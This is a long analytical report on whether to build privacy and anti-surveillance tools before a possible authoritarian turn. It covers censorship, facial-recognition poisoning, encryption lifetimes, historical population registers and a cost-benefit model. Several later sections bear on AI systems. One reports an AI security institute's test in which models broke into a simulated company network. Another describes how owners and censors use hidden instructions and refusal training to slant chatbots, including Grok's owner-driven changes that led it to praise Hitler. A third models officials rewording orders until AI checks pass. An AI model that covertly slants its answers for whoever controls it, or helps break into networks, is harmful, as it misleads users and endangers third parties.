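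Iranian officials have given conflicting accounts of whether Starlink terminals worked. The head of the national cybersecurity centre said in October that Iran had disabled some of them in January, but didn't explain how. A few days earlier, a deputy telecommunications minister had said that if Starlink kept spreading, the state would have to cut off the electricity in the next crisis. Both could be right, if jamming works against a few terminals in a few cities but fails against many. Cutting off electricity, including to hospitals and factories, does a government much more harm than cutting internet connections at the border.

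After a shutdown ends, ordinary VPNs become useful again, though less reliably than before. In June 2026, *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reported that users could hardly reach Instagram or TikTok even with a VPN. By October, the authorities admitted that the great majority of Iranians used VPNs to reach blocked sites.

Iran spent more than a decade preparing a domestic network that can run on its own. A newly authoritarian government would not have one at first, but it might be able to buy part of the system. Kerley (2025), in *Autocrats' Digital Advances Underscore the Need for Civil Society*, describes leaked documents in which the Chinese company Geedge Networks offered foreign governments a commercial version of the Great Firewall.

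### Russia's slower method

Russia has mostly avoided sudden nationwide internet shutdowns and has instead made protective tools less useful over several years. It blocked Tor in December 2021, when about 300,000 Russians used it every day, and Signal in August 2024. A year later it restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and from September 2025 it required shops to sell phones with Max, a state-backed messaging app, preinstalled. A law that took effect the same month fines people who deliberately search for material on the state's list of extremist content, and it makes using a VPN an aggravating circumstance in a crime. Even so, the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found in March 2025 that roughly a third of Russians used a VPN at least occasionally.

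These measures remove each of Hobbs and Roberts's conditions, because the blocks come gradually, Max is a substitute, and punishment is more likely. If an elected government did the same, millions of people might never rush to install protective tools all at once.

### Mobile phones and protest in Africa

Even when people can communicate, their government may not change what it does. The best large-scale evidence comes from ordinary mobile phones. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2019) compared the spread of phone coverage with the number of protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012, in squares of land about 55 kilometres on each side.

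Phone companies build masts where people and money are, and those places may have more protests anyway. Manacorda and Tesei therefore used lightning, which damages phone equipment and so slowed the spread of coverage for a reason unrelated to politics. They could then compare places with more and less lightning in the same country and attribute differences in protests to phones. They checked that lightning had no connection with protests before mobile phones arrived.

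Mobile phone coverage made no difference to protests on average. But when a country's economic growth fell by four percentage points, the number of protests per person rose by 8 to 23% more in places with full coverage than in places with none. Surveys of individuals suggest this was because people with phones reacted more strongly to bad economic news and were more likely to join protests when others did. The effect was larger in countries that were not democracies and where the state controlled the media.

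Phones seem to help people act on existing grievances. Most of the mobile coverage in the study was for calls and text messages, which phone companies and governments can intercept, so the finding is about being able to communicate at all and provides little evidence on the value of secrecy. Manacorda and Tesei also counted protests without measuring whether they achieved anything. The study therefore supports keeping networks open more than it supports encrypting what travels over them.

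### Tools against facial recognition

Encryption doesn't protect people from facial recognition. Barez and colleagues want researchers to develop tools that let people confuse recognition systems, and several already exist. The best known is Fawkes, which Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2020. It alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. If a company collects the altered photographs from the web and trains a system on them, the system learns the wrong features and shouldn't recognise the same person on a street camera. In the Chicago tests, Fawkes protected people at least 95% of the time, and every time against the commercial services tested.

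Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested Fawkes, which people had downloaded more than 500,000 times by then, and a similar tool called LowKey against newer systems. The protection failed if a company could run the tool itself, because it could then train a system to ignore the alterations. Companies could also wait, because the alterations no longer worked on later recognition models, which were built with better methods.

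The reason is that a user alters a photograph once, before posting it, but the alteration has to work against every system built afterwards. When the company improves its model, it can run the new version on all the photographs it has already collected, which the user can no longer change. Better protective software would help only with photographs posted later.

People can change what they wear, but face recognition systems adapt to that too. In July 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 89 commercial programs on pictures of people in face masks. The best programs, which normally failed to match about 0.3% of pairs of photos of the same person, failed on about 5%, and many others failed on 20 to 50%. By December, newer versions from some companies had cut their errors on masked faces by up to a factor of ten. The companies wanted their products to work during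 the pandemic, so masks became less effective against recognition without anyone setting out to help a government.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such tools break when the model changes, and they list protection that survives updates as an unsolved problem. For now, a person who relies on altered photographs to stay anonymous may be less safe than someone who posts no photographs, because the protection can fail without warning.

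### How long today's encryption will last

As with altered photographs, an agency that can't read an encrypted message today can record it and wait for a better method, and the sender can't encrypt that copy again. To be safe from an authoritarian turn in 2045, a private conversation from 2026 has to stay secret for at least 19 years.

RSA encryption relies on a number that is easy to make by multiplying two large primes but very hard to factor back into them. The longer the number, measured in bits, the stronger the encryption. The public record for factoring one was 512 bits in 1999 and 829 bits in 2020. In September 2026 it rose to 862 bits and, 16 days later, to 896. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that AI agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips. It also reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the 896-bit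 record, thinks many organisations with large fleets of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

By the usual estimate for the best known method, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. Factoring a 2,048-bit number, the common minimum today, takes tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit one. The records therefore endanger old archives that used short keys, such as encrypted email from the 1990s and 2000s, but not current RSA keys. A large quantum computer would break RSA at any practical key length, and would also break the newer systems based on elliptic curves. In 2023, Signal added protection against quantum computers to the start of new conversations, but this helps only with messages sent since then.

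The estimate assumes that nobody finds a much faster method. That assumption rests on decades of failure by experts, and in 2026 AI systems overturned several beliefs that rested on the same kind of evidence. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes one case, in which an AI system found a way to multiply whole numbers faster than most experts thought possible. The gain was tiny and doesn't break any code, but it is a reason to trust the assumption less over 20 years.

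Hacking is the more immediate problem because it bypasses encryption, as the Pegasus spyware did in Poland. In *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism* (Schneier on Security, 2025), security expert Bruce Schneier argues that encryption won't protect anyone an intelligence agency singles out, but that even the largest agency can single out only a limited number of people. Several readers replied that AI would remove that limit.

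Later results give the readers some support. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for the better model was $168. At that price, $10 million would pay for about 60,000 attempts. The test was easier than a real break-in because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access. An up-to-date phone is also a different kind of target. But if the cost of a break-in keeps falling, Schneier's distinction between targeted and mass surveillance gets weaker.

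AI can also help the makers of protective tools find and fix flaws before attackers do, which favours projects with the money and staff to keep up. A messaging app that volunteers finish in 2026 and then leave alone would probably be unsafe long before an authoritarian turn in 2040, so building early also means paying for maintenance every year until then. Deleting data has no such running cost, because no future method can recover a record once every copy is gone.

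### The Oxford paper's objections

Barez and colleagues address the objection that their proposals miss the real bottleneck, which is law. They agree that privacy law and oversight are indispensable, but reply that many regulators can't check whether an opaque system obeys the law. Differential privacy and certified explanations would give regulators something to verify. That helps only while the regulators are independent, and Orbán's government replaced Hungary's data protection commissioner early in its rule.

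Another objection is that governments and large companies will always win the arms race. Barez and colleagues reply that even a partial loss of accuracy makes repression more expensive and can create doubt in court, and that cheap tools such as Tor and PGP, an email-encryption program from 1991, have shifted power toward citizens, but they give no measurements. The field data suggest that the outcome depends on which side can respond last. After Iran blocked Psiphon, its engineers could change how it connected, and 1.5 million people stayed online. Someone whose photographs are already in a company's database has no similar way to respond.

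Critics also say that safeguards legitimise systems that governments should not use at all. For example, a face-recognition network with a privacy certificate may be easier to defend in parliament than one without. Barez and colleagues agree that some uses should be banned, but reply that tools for confusing surveillance are useful before a ban and when a ban isn't enforced. They add that privacy protection and explanations can reduce harm where society hasn't decided whether to allow a use. SlimmeCheck, the welfare system that Amsterdam opened to auditors and then abandoned, is a small piece of evidence for their view.

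Barez and colleagues also want explanations of automated decisions to come from methods with statistical guarantees, because explanations can leak private data or mislead. They argue that other safeguards are still needed even if AI can run on people's own devices, because most systems are still run centrally and a person with a private device can still be coerced locally.

### Seized phones, threats and bans

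Officials don't have to defeat a tool if they can arrest the person who uses it. Barez and colleagues mention this in a single sentence about the limits of technical safeguards, but it deserves far more space. Schneier says more directly that encryption protects a phone that is switched off, but not one that a border agent makes its owner unlock. Encryption also doesn't hide who is writing to whom, or when, and the contacts on one seized phone can become the next targets.

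Authorities can treat having a protective tool as evidence against the user. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports that the police system in Xinjiang treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including many VPNs and WhatsApp. In 2025, the Iranian parliament passed a bill that put the use of satellite internet such as Starlink in a category of crime that can carry the death penalty. Hobbs and Roberts limited their findings to places where punishment is unlikely, and nobody has run an experiment like Chen and Yang's in a place where using the tool could lead to prison.

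Still, coercion takes time and people. An officer who searches phones by hand can get through perhaps a few dozen a day, whereas an agency that reads unencrypted traffic can search everyone's messages at once. Encryption therefore forces a government to choose its targets, and messages that delete themselves leave less for it to find on each phone. Schneier warns that this protection shrinks when repression is local. An official responsible for one apartment block has time to look through every resident's messages. Software that reads a seized phone in seconds would also reduce the protection.

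Popularity is the best defence against a ban. Schneier recommends Signal above other messaging apps, but advises people in countries where having it looks suspicious to use WhatsApp, because everyone has that. If only dissidents use an app, having it identifies them, and a government can outlaw it with little public anger. An app that half the country uses for family photographs is hard to ban without angering people who don't care about politics, which helps explain why VPNs remain so common in Iran. The students in Chen and Yang's study who paid to keep their access mostly for Google and entertainment would provide the same kind of cover.

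This is the strongest argument in the evidence for spreading tools before an authoritarian turn, and it qualifies the lesson of the Instagram block. People can wait to install a tool until they need it if punishment is mild, but where having the tool is a crime, it protects people much better when millions already have it.

### Criminal use and its scale

The features that protect a dissident from the police also protect a drug trafficker. French and Dutch police showed the extent of this in 2020, when they got into EncroChat, a company that sold encrypted phones to about 60,000 users. By 2023 the operation had led to 6,558 arrests, according to the European police agency Europol. The police put software on the phones that copied the messages, without breaking the encryption, so targeted hacking still worked against criminals who used strong protection. But EncroChat was a niche product with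 largely criminal customers, so the case is weak evidence about the users of ordinary apps.

The best estimate for a tool that anybody can use is for Tor. Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020, *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately in free countries*) ran about 1% of the computers through which people enter the network. They could see whether a user went on to ordinary websites or to hidden services, which are reachable only inside Tor and had been found by earlier research to be mostly illicit.

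| Where the user was | Share of Tor users likely to be using it for illicit purposes on an average day |
|---|---|
| Free countries | 7.8% |
| Partly free countries | 6.7% |
| Countries that are not free | 4.8% |

The measure is crude, because some hidden services are legal, including versions of Facebook and news sites, and criminals can also use Tor to reach ordinary websites. Even if the figures are too low by half, most people use Tor for something other than crime. The pattern across countries matters more for the decision to build early, because it suggests the harm is concentrated in democracies while much of the political benefit goes to people in autocracies. A country that builds such tools and never turns authoritarian would bear most of that harm for the sake of people elsewhere.

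Measuring misuse by the share of users also hides how serious the crimes are. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children receives reports of child sexual abuse material from technology companies, which find much of it by scanning what people send. Companies reported about 36 million incidents in 2023 and 29 million in 2024, and the centre linked the fall partly to Meta's decision to encrypt Messenger from end to end. Crimes can go unreported, and one offender can generate thousands of reports, so nobody can say how many children the change affected. But the fall is the clearest large-scale sign that encryption removes information that police in a democracy use for purposes almost everyone supports.

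## What new governments inherited, and how long protection took to build

Encryption can hide what people write to one another, but much of the information a state holds about its citizens comes from forms they had to fill in. The next government inherits those records.

### The Dutch population register

In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistics office, reported rapid progress on a population register that would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He expected the register, which also recorded religion, to simplify local government and help social research, according to *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a review of how states have misused population data.

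Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940. The following January, the occupation government ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and 160,820 people did. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports hardly any known refusals. J. L. Lentz, who by then ran the population register, quickly adapted it to create special registers of Jews and Roma. The Germans did collect new data, but the existing system made the data easy to file and check. An official who suspected a forged identity card could compare it with the register.

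More Jews from the Netherlands died than from Belgium or France, and those who died were a far larger share of the country's Jewish population. The table combines figures from Croes with figures from *The Netherlands*, a comparison Griffioen and Zeller wrote for the Anne Frank House.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish population | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Share who survived | 27% | 60% | 75% |
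| Control of the deportations | German police, almost alone | German police, with less freedom | French government had a large say |
| Arrests by the country's own police | 1 in 4 | 1 in 6 | 2 in 3 |
| Organised help with hiding | Mostly after spring 1943 | Soon after July 1942 | Soon after July 1942 |

Historians disagree about how much the register contributed. J. C. H. Blom, whose work Croes reviews, gave most weight to the efficient Dutch civil service, especially its almost complete registration and hard-to-forge identity cards. Griffioen and Zeller instead stress German police methods. In the Netherlands the police avoided open violence and issued tens of thousands of exemptions, which they later cancelled one by one. In Belgium they relied on violent raids, which drove the remaining Jews into hiding.

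Croes and a colleague, Peter Tammes, tested such explanations by comparing places within the Netherlands. They matched wartime lists of Jewish residents with the names of the dead and found that 25% survived in Amsterdam, 52% in Enschede and 12% in Winschoten. Officials registered Jews in the same way everywhere, so registration cannot explain the differences. Survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German. Croes concludes that the register could at most make persecution easier.

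This disproves the idea that everyone on the list was doomed, but it shows little about the national average. A factor that is the same everywhere can lower survival in every town without causing any difference between towns. Croes's comparison would look the same whether the register cut the national survival rate by five percentage points or by thirty.

The most direct evidence that the register cost lives is also disputed. Seltzer and Anderson write that Jewish refugees from abroad survived more often than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registering. Croes found no difference in survival between German and Dutch Jews. The register probably cost lives, but the 33-point gap between the Netherlands and Belgium is not a measure of its effect.

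By 1943 the Dutch resistance considered the register dangerous enough to attack. On 27 March a group disguised as policemen entered Amsterdam's registry office, sedated the guards and set off explosives among the files. They destroyed about 15% of the records, and the Germans executed twelve people for the attack.

### Afghanistan in 2021

Western governments spent years helping Afghanistan build digital identity and payroll systems. The Taliban gained control of those systems after taking Kabul in August 2021. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (2022) reports that they held data such as iris scans, fingerprints, home addresses and relatives' names, and suggests that the Taliban may already have used the systems against some people. The Taliban also captured handheld scanners that American forces had used to identify people. According to Biometric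 Update's *Biometric data privacy could be life or death in Afghanistan* (2021), an American journalist reported that the Pentagon had hoped to collect biometric data from four in five Afghans.

It is uncertain whether the Taliban can read this data. One American veteran thought they might need help with the scanners, possibly from Pakistan. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* calls their access to the databases "far from clear" even after the Human Rights Watch findings. Even so, Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* (2022) found that tens of thousands of people, including former judges and police officers, were still in hiding a year after the takeover because they feared that the Taliban would trace them digitally.

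Afghanistan is useful evidence about timing, although it fell to an insurgent army, not to an elected leader who turned authoritarian. The United States announced in April 2021 that its troops would leave, and the data was still there when Kabul fell four months later.

### The United States in 2025 and 2026

US federal agencies began to combine their data while the country still held competitive elections. Americans have to give the federal government information about their income, travel, health and military service, and laws have long limited how agencies can share it. Bruce Schneier writes in an essay on Schneier on Security that earlier administrations largely followed those laws, but the second Trump administration no longer seems to follow them. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that Trump created in January 2025, took data from several agencies,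 and the software company Palantir combined separate streams of government data into one system.

The administration had a legitimate reason for some of this. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified records to help find fraud and waste, and agencies had estimated their improper payments for 2024 at $162 billion. Many stable democracies also link their registers.

The later uses are harder to defend. In August 2025 the tax agency gave immigration officials the addresses of about 47,000 people. A federal judge blocked further sharing in November. In January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that two DOGE employees at the Social Security Administration had been in contact with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. One of them had signed an agreement with the group about voter data. The department said it had not seen evidence that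 the group received any Social Security records.

Schneier also points to mortgage records. In 2025 the administration accused several of the president's opponents of mortgage fraud, using details they had supplied when they took out home loans. The administration called this ordinary law enforcement. Schneier replies that the government requires people to disclose so much that it can find something to prosecute in almost anyone's file.

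An earlier American case shows that a legal promise of confidentiality can fail without an authoritarian turn. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Census Bureau gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and the army used the bureau's help to remove them to camps. Census law promised confidentiality, but Seltzer and Anderson found that the bureau's director was willing to break that promise even before Congress suspended it in 1942.

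### Why existing data is hardest to protect late

Existing records can be protected only if whoever holds them acts, and after an authoritarian turn the holder is the threat. Citizens can clean up their own accounts, as Schneier recommends, but they can't withdraw tax returns they have already filed.

Copies make data harder to destroy. In 1946 the Dutch government ordered municipalities to send in the cards marked with a J, for "Jew", so that it could destroy them. Many municipalities had kept copies of the lists they had made for the German police, and Croes used those copies sixty years later for the study of survival. Citizens under a hostile government have little chance of removing every copy of their data when even a government that wanted the data gone couldn't do it.

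The facts also stay useful for a long time, because people can't change their fingerprints or a grandparent's religion. Protection for this information has to be in place before the new government takes office. People can still install an encrypted app after that, and Venezuelans had two decades to do so.

Seltzer and Anderson therefore say the ultimate safeguard is not to collect or keep data that links a person to a vulnerable group. The Dutch removed religion from the register soon after the war, and a French law of 1978 forbids storing people's racial origins or political opinions on computers. A government that needs statistics can survey a sample, which doesn't produce a complete list of any group. One survey kept names and answers in separate files and stored the file linking them in another country, out of reach of domestic courts.

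These measures have drawbacks. Nobody knows which fact a future government will use to choose its targets, and past persecutors have singled out city dwellers and even people who could read. Some minority groups also want detailed data because it helps them prove discrimination. The 1941 order shows that a new government can collect data its predecessor did not, though it then has to ask people openly, and some may lie.

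### From first work to wide use

Communication tools can help even people who adopt them late, but only if somebody has already built them. The table gives dates for three successes, separating the years engineers needed to make something usable from the years it took to spread.

| Protection | First work | First usable version | Wide use | Years to build | Years to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
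| Onion routing and Tor | 1995, US Naval Research Laboratory | 2002, public Tor network | About 2014, some two million users a day | 7 | 12 |
| Signal protocol | 2010, the app TextSecure | 2014, TextSecure with the new protocol | 2016, more than a billion WhatsApp users | 4 | 2 |
| Encrypted web traffic | 1994, the browser company Netscape | 1995, Netscape's browser | 2017, half of pages loaded in Firefox | 1 | 22 |

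"Wide use" means very different numbers of users for different tools. Tor's two million daily users are a tiny share of people online, and it has never come close to WhatsApp's reach. Only Signal, which took six years, reached wide use in less time than the eight years Hungary took to go from Orbán's victory to electoral autocracy.

Encryption spread fastest where users had nothing to do. WhatsApp's engineers added the Signal protocol in ordinary updates, so a billion people got end-to-end encryption without choosing it. But website owners had to get a certificate, a file that proves a site's identity to browsers, and many had to pay for it and install it by hand. In December 2015 the non-profit project Let's Encrypt opened a service that issued free certificates automatically. About 39% of pages loaded in Firefox were encrypted at the time, and about 80% were four years later. Edward Snowden's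 2013 leaks about American surveillance and Google's decision to label unencrypted sites "not secure" also helped.

Even a company that already has the technology can take years to turn it on for everyone. Facebook offered the Signal protocol in Messenger as an option in 2016, announced in 2019 that it would become the default, and began the switch in December 2023. Governments objected throughout, largely because they feared encryption would hide child abuse. Relying on a few large companies also makes protection easier to remove. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain after the government reportedly demanded access.

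These lead times are probably too short as a guide to new projects, because they come only from three tools that succeeded. PGP was usable when it came out in 1991, but 35 years later few people encrypt their email with it.

### How far AI shortens lead time

AI has already changed the building stage. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that nearly all new code at Anthropic, an AI company, was written by its own model, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. If AI made building ten times faster but the tools spread no faster, Signal's lead time would fall from 6 years to 2.4 and Tor's from 19 to 12.7, but that of web encryption would fall only from 23 to 22.1. The gain depends on how much of the delay was due to engineering.

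Establishing that new encryption is secure takes longer than writing the code. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST invited proposals for encryption that quantum computers couldn't break, and it published the first standards in August 2024. One candidate, SIKE, survived nearly five years of expert scrutiny before two mathematicians broke it in 2022, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. A messaging app that had adopted SIKE early would have exposed its users. The US government expects to need until 2035 to move its own systems to the new standards.

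Old hardware adds more delay. Browsers and phones carry a built-in list of the certificate issuers they trust, and Let's Encrypt created its own entry for that list in 2015. Five years later about a third of Android phones were still running software too old to include it. The project had to rely on an older organisation's entry to keep sites working on those phones.

AI could speed up some of this work. It can attack proposed designs, which might have exposed SIKE's flaw sooner, and write machine-checked proofs that a program does what its designers specified. It can also rewrite the old software that delays many upgrades. But users still have to decide whom to trust, and a tool that a state runs as a trap can look as polished as a genuine one when AI writes both.

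Databases built decades apart in incompatible formats used to be slow to combine, which gave citizens some accidental protection. AI can read and match such records quickly. It shortens the time needed to build protective tools, but also the warning time before a government can pool its data.

### Rules for government AI after a change of power

A new government also inherits the AI systems its predecessor used to run welfare offices and regulators, along with the rules for checking them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show when making those rules stricter and clearer could help an autocrat, though most proposals assume it makes the systems safer.

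The model has three stages. First, laws and budgets set the safeguards, such as independent reviewers and courts that can reverse a decision quickly. Next, a legislature or agency acting in good faith decides how much of its work to run through AI (the scale, x) and how far to standardise the checks on the results (the codification, s). It wants cheaper services but knows that the next leader may be an autocrat. Finally, the new leader takes over and, if an autocrat, tries to escape the limits on power.

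An authoritarian leader can break the law outright. Standard checks and good records make this easier to detect, so the chance that it succeeds, F₀, falls as codification rises. The leader can also work within procedure, in areas where the law is unclear. Each check ends in "pass" or "flag", so officials can draft an order, see whether it passes, reword it and try again. Peterson calls the line between the two results the "alignment surface". The more uniform the checks are, the more officials learn from each attempt that they can use in the next.

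The model combines the two routes like this:

μ = μ₀ + η × x × s

F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × e^(−μ)

μ is how exposed the system is to abuse within procedure. μ₀ is the exposure that would exist without standardised AI, and η is how much standardised AI adds. Strong safeguards lower both μ₀ and η. F is the chance that an autocrat already in office succeeds by either route.

The table shows an invented example with μ₀ = 0.05 and η = 1. As codification rises, the chance of succeeding by open lawbreaking falls from 60% to 5%, quickly at first and then more slowly.

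| Codification | Open lawbreaking succeeds | Either route succeeds, AI handles 10% of decisions | Either route succeeds, AI handles 80% of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 26% | 48% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 19% | 52% |
| 1 | 5% | 18% | 59% |

Every increase in codification helps when AI handles few decisions. When AI handles most of them, further increases start to do harm a little before the halfway point, because open lawbreaking is already difficult by then and officials keep getting better at passing the checks.

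As AI processes more cases, fixed rules also have to settle a larger share of them. If human reviewers can handle 2% of all cases and AI processes 80%, at most one AI case in forty can go to a person, and fixed rules have to settle the rest. Pressure to cut costs can therefore push a government past the danger point even if no one weakens a safeguard. Later democratic governments may repair only part of the damage because rebuilding the system is expensive.

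In Peterson's model, records that let outsiders see what happened always reduce the risk, and uniform pass-or-flag rules that insiders can learn always increase it. The trouble comes from reforms that combine the two. Peterson suggests limiting how many versions of an order officials can submit, separating the people who test an order from those who carry it out, and giving courts the means to reverse abuses quickly.

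This is a theory without data, and the reversal depends on its assumptions. According to Peterson's appendix, the reversal can disappear if clearer rules shrink the legal grey area fast enough. The model also fits some leaders better than others. Orbán didn't need to look for loopholes, because his two-thirds majority could rewrite the law. A leader who faces independent courts and can't change the constitution, as in Poland after 2015, has more reason to search for orders that pass as legal.

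The argument matters for Barez and colleagues' proposal to give regulators certified explanations of automated decisions. These explanations would help outside regulators, but if officials could see them before issuing an order, they could learn how to word it. The older friction created by human officials would also weaken. Human officials leak, delay and disagree, so a leader's wording that satisfies one office may still fail at the next.

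### Alignment methods in a censor's hands

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that the same methods serve anyone who controls a model, including a censor. They pair the main methods with reported cases.

| Method | Ordinary use | Reported political use | Effort and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
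| Filtering the training data | Remove abuse and private details | Chinese companies remove "problematic" material | Very costly, but the model never learns what is missing |
| Training the model on preferred answers | Refuse to explain how to build a bomb | China's regulator reportedly requires 5,000 to 10,000 questions that models must refuse, about half of them political | Moderate cost, and others can sometimes undo it |
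| Hidden instructions and output filters | Set a chatbot's role and block harmful replies | The Chinese model Yi-large replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal | Cheap and immediate, but superficial |

Private owners can do this too. After Elon Musk publicly disagreed with answers from Grok, his company's chatbot, the company made changes, apparently including new hidden instructions, that moved it towards his views. Some of the changes also led it to praise Hitler. Ball and Hackemann describe the Trump administration pressing companies to remove instructions about diversity. The administration's supporters say it is removing a political bias that the companies had put in.

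Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that censors have simpler methods, such as banning foreign models, as China has done. They also note that courts and laws in democracies restrict such abuse, but only while the government obeys them. A harder question is how much alignment research adds, since keyword filters are much older than chatbots and the paper does not estimate how much less effective China's censorship would be without the newer methods. These methods probably make censorship more precise, since a crude filter also blocks harmless questions and annoys people who don't care about politics.

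They want the research to continue, because badly aligned chatbots have already harmed vulnerable users and more autonomous systems could do much greater damage. They propose independent tests for political bias and censorship, more openness about how companies train models, and enough competing models that users can switch.

The competing models would have to exist beforehand, because a government with power over a company could have its chatbot's hidden instructions changed within hours, while training a rival model takes months and a great deal of money. A model that people have already downloaded would keep giving the same answers. But that protection depends on the text the model was trained on. Researchers have found that Western models give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in that script has already passed through China's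 censors.

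## A calculation of when building early pays

*Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible*, the 2025 forum post that collected forecasts about American democracy, opens with the question of how probable a takeover would have to be for readers to think more effort worthwhile. That is the break-even probability, and it can be calculated with a little algebra once someone has put numbers on the tool, its price and the warning.

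### Three policies and what each costs

An engineer, a foundation or a government can build a protective tool now, wait and build it only if an alarm sounds, or never build it. Comparing these policies requires six quantities, all for the same period, here 25 years. The values in the table are illustrative, not estimates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of an authoritarian turn | varies |
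| B | Loss a turn would bring | $1 trillion |
| e | Share of that loss the tool would avert | 1% |
| c | Cost of the tool | $100 million |
| q | If a turn comes, the chance that a warning comes early enough to build | 0.25 |
| s | Chance that an alarm sounds at all, true or false | 0.3 |

Never building leaves an average loss of pB. Building now costs c for certain and removes a share e of the loss if a turn comes. Someone who waits pays c only if an alarm sounds, which costs sc on average. If a turn comes, the tool is ready with probability q, so waiting removes a share qe of the loss on average.

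Never build: pB

Build now: c + p(1 − e)B

Wait: sc + p(1 − qe)B

Building now beats never building when c + p(1 − e)B < pB. Subtracting pB from both sides leaves c < peB, so

p > c / (eB).

Building now beats waiting when c + p(1 − e)B < sc + p(1 − qe)B, which simplifies to (1 − s)c < (1 − q)peB, so

p > (1 − s)c / ((1 − q)eB).

In the simplified inequality, (1 − s)c is the average saving from waiting, since the alarm may never sound, and (1 − q)peB is the expected loss from turns that come without a usable warning. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the same rule for business investment, concluding that a firm should invest only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

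In the example, the tool would save $10 billion (eB) if a turn happened. Building now is the best policy if p is above 1%, because it beats never building above 1% and beats waiting above about 0.9%. Waiting isn't the best policy at any probability in this example. It beats never building only if p is above 1.2%, from the formula sc / (qeB), and building now is better still at those probabilities. Waiting can be the best policy only if q is larger than s, but here the alarm sounds in 30% of all possible futures (s) and sounds in time in only 25% of those that end in a turn (q).

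If q rises to 0.9, building now is best only when the probability of a turn is above 7%, and waiting is best between 0.33% and 7%. If e falls to 0.01% instead, the tool saves only $100 million in a turn, so even if a turn were certain, the savings would only cover the cost.

Weather forecasters have used a simpler version of this model since the early 20th century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a user who can pay C to avoid a loss of L and should do so whenever the probability of bad weather is above C/L. The same threshold applies to choosing between building now and never building, if the tool prevents the whole loss. Richardson also shows that the maximum value of a yes-or-no forecast, as a share of a perfect forecast's value, is its hit rate minus its false alarm rate. In the example, that is 0.25 minus about 0.3, so the alarm is worthless. With q at 0.9,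 it would be worth up to 60% as much as perfect foresight.

### Which inputs decide the answer

The next table gives the cheapest policy for four probabilities over 25 years. The lowest, 1%, is the risk for the United States in Treisman's Polity model. The next, 7%, is the upper limit for the rich Western democracies that have had no breakdown since 1980. The two highest combine the forecast for the United States up to 2030 with a historical rate after that, one using a low rate and the other a high rate. In every row c is $100 million, B is $1 trillion and s is 0.3.

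| Tool and warning | p = 1% | p = 7% | p = 18% | p = 37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1%, q = 0.25 | Build now or never (equal) | Build now | Build now | Build now |
| e = 1%, q = 0.9 | Wait | Wait or build now (equal) | Build now | Build now |
| e = 0.1%, q = 0.25 | Never | Never | Build now | Build now |
| e = 0.1%, q = 0.9 | Never | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| e = 0.01%, q = 0.25 | Never | Never | Never | Never |
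| e = 0.01%, q = 0.9 | Never | Never | Never | Wait, by a small margin |

Other estimates of p fall within this range or just below it. Treisman's article for Good Authority put the American risk in 2016 at less than 1 in 3,000 a year, or 0.8% over 25 years. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a blog post about the risk in 2020, argued for 0.2% to 1% a year, or 5% to 22% over 25 years, partly because the risks of different democracies are not independent.

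If a tool averts 1% of the loss, even the sceptics' estimate of p is about high enough to justify building it, but if it averts only 0.01%, even the highest estimate is too low. Uncertainty about e, the share of the loss a tool averts, therefore often matters more than disagreement about p. Estimates of p differ by a factor of 37, while nobody knows e to within a factor of 100. The experiments measured who used a tool, what they read and whether they got online, but nobody has measured how much of the harm of an authoritarian government a tool prevents.

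The value of e is smaller than enthusiasts may assume, for two reasons. It counts only the additional share of the loss prevented, so a new messaging app gets credit only for protection that Signal and WhatsApp would not have provided anyway. It is also an average over every kind of authoritarian turn, including those in which soldiers or packed courts do the damage and private messages hardly matter.

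Warning matters less than the tool, but it helps some kinds of protection more than others. Venezuelans had about two decades between Chávez's election and the blocking of Tor, which suggests a high q for apps that already exist somewhere. For a database that a new government will inherit, q is close to zero unless officials delete it at the first sign of trouble, and they rarely do. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for software than for limits on what the state collects.

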